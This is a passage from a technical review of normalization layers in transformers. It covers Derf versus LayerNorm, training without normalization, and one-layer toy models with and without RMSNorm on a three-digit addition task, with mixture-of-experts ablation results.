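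In all ten models that Chen and colleagues compared, training loss was higher with Derf than with normalization. They conclude that Derf fits the training data less closely but generalizes better, perhaps because it cannot adapt its scale to each input. The language result gives little support for this advantage, since Derf only matched LayerNorm on language modeling, even after they tuned the starting value of $\alpha$. Reducing overfitting may help less in language models that see most of their training text only once.

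*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* reports lower losses at 24 and 36 layers for its constant-length designs than for pre-norm models with DyT, so an elementwise function that matches pre-norm isn't necessarily the best alternative.

### Toy models with and without RMSNorm

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* predicts that training from scratch without any normalization will work only for small language models. The 7-billion-parameter design by He and colleagues is a partial counterexample, because such designs usually kept some normalization inside attention.

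Interpretability researchers often leave normalization out of very small models, where the logits are then an exact sum of the components' contributions. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) left it out of one-layer transformers, then checked the results against models with RMSNorm. One task was to add 7 to a three-digit number. Some models had an ordinary feed-forward block, and others had a mixture of experts, which sends each token through one of four smaller networks.

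After training, Smithline and Mascioli set the feed-forward output to zero. The mixture-of-experts models got 44.3% of the output digits right, compared with 11.9% for the ordinary models, which suggests that attention was doing more of the calculation in the mixture-of-experts models. The models with RMSNorm showed the same qualitative patterns, with smaller differences between architectures.

A final RMSNorm cannot cause this narrowing just by rescaling the logits, because rescaling doesn't change which logit is highest. The models with RMSNorm probably learned to divide the work somewhat differently between attention and the feed-forward block. Toy models without normalization may therefore show the right mechanism but exaggerate its effect in a normalized model.
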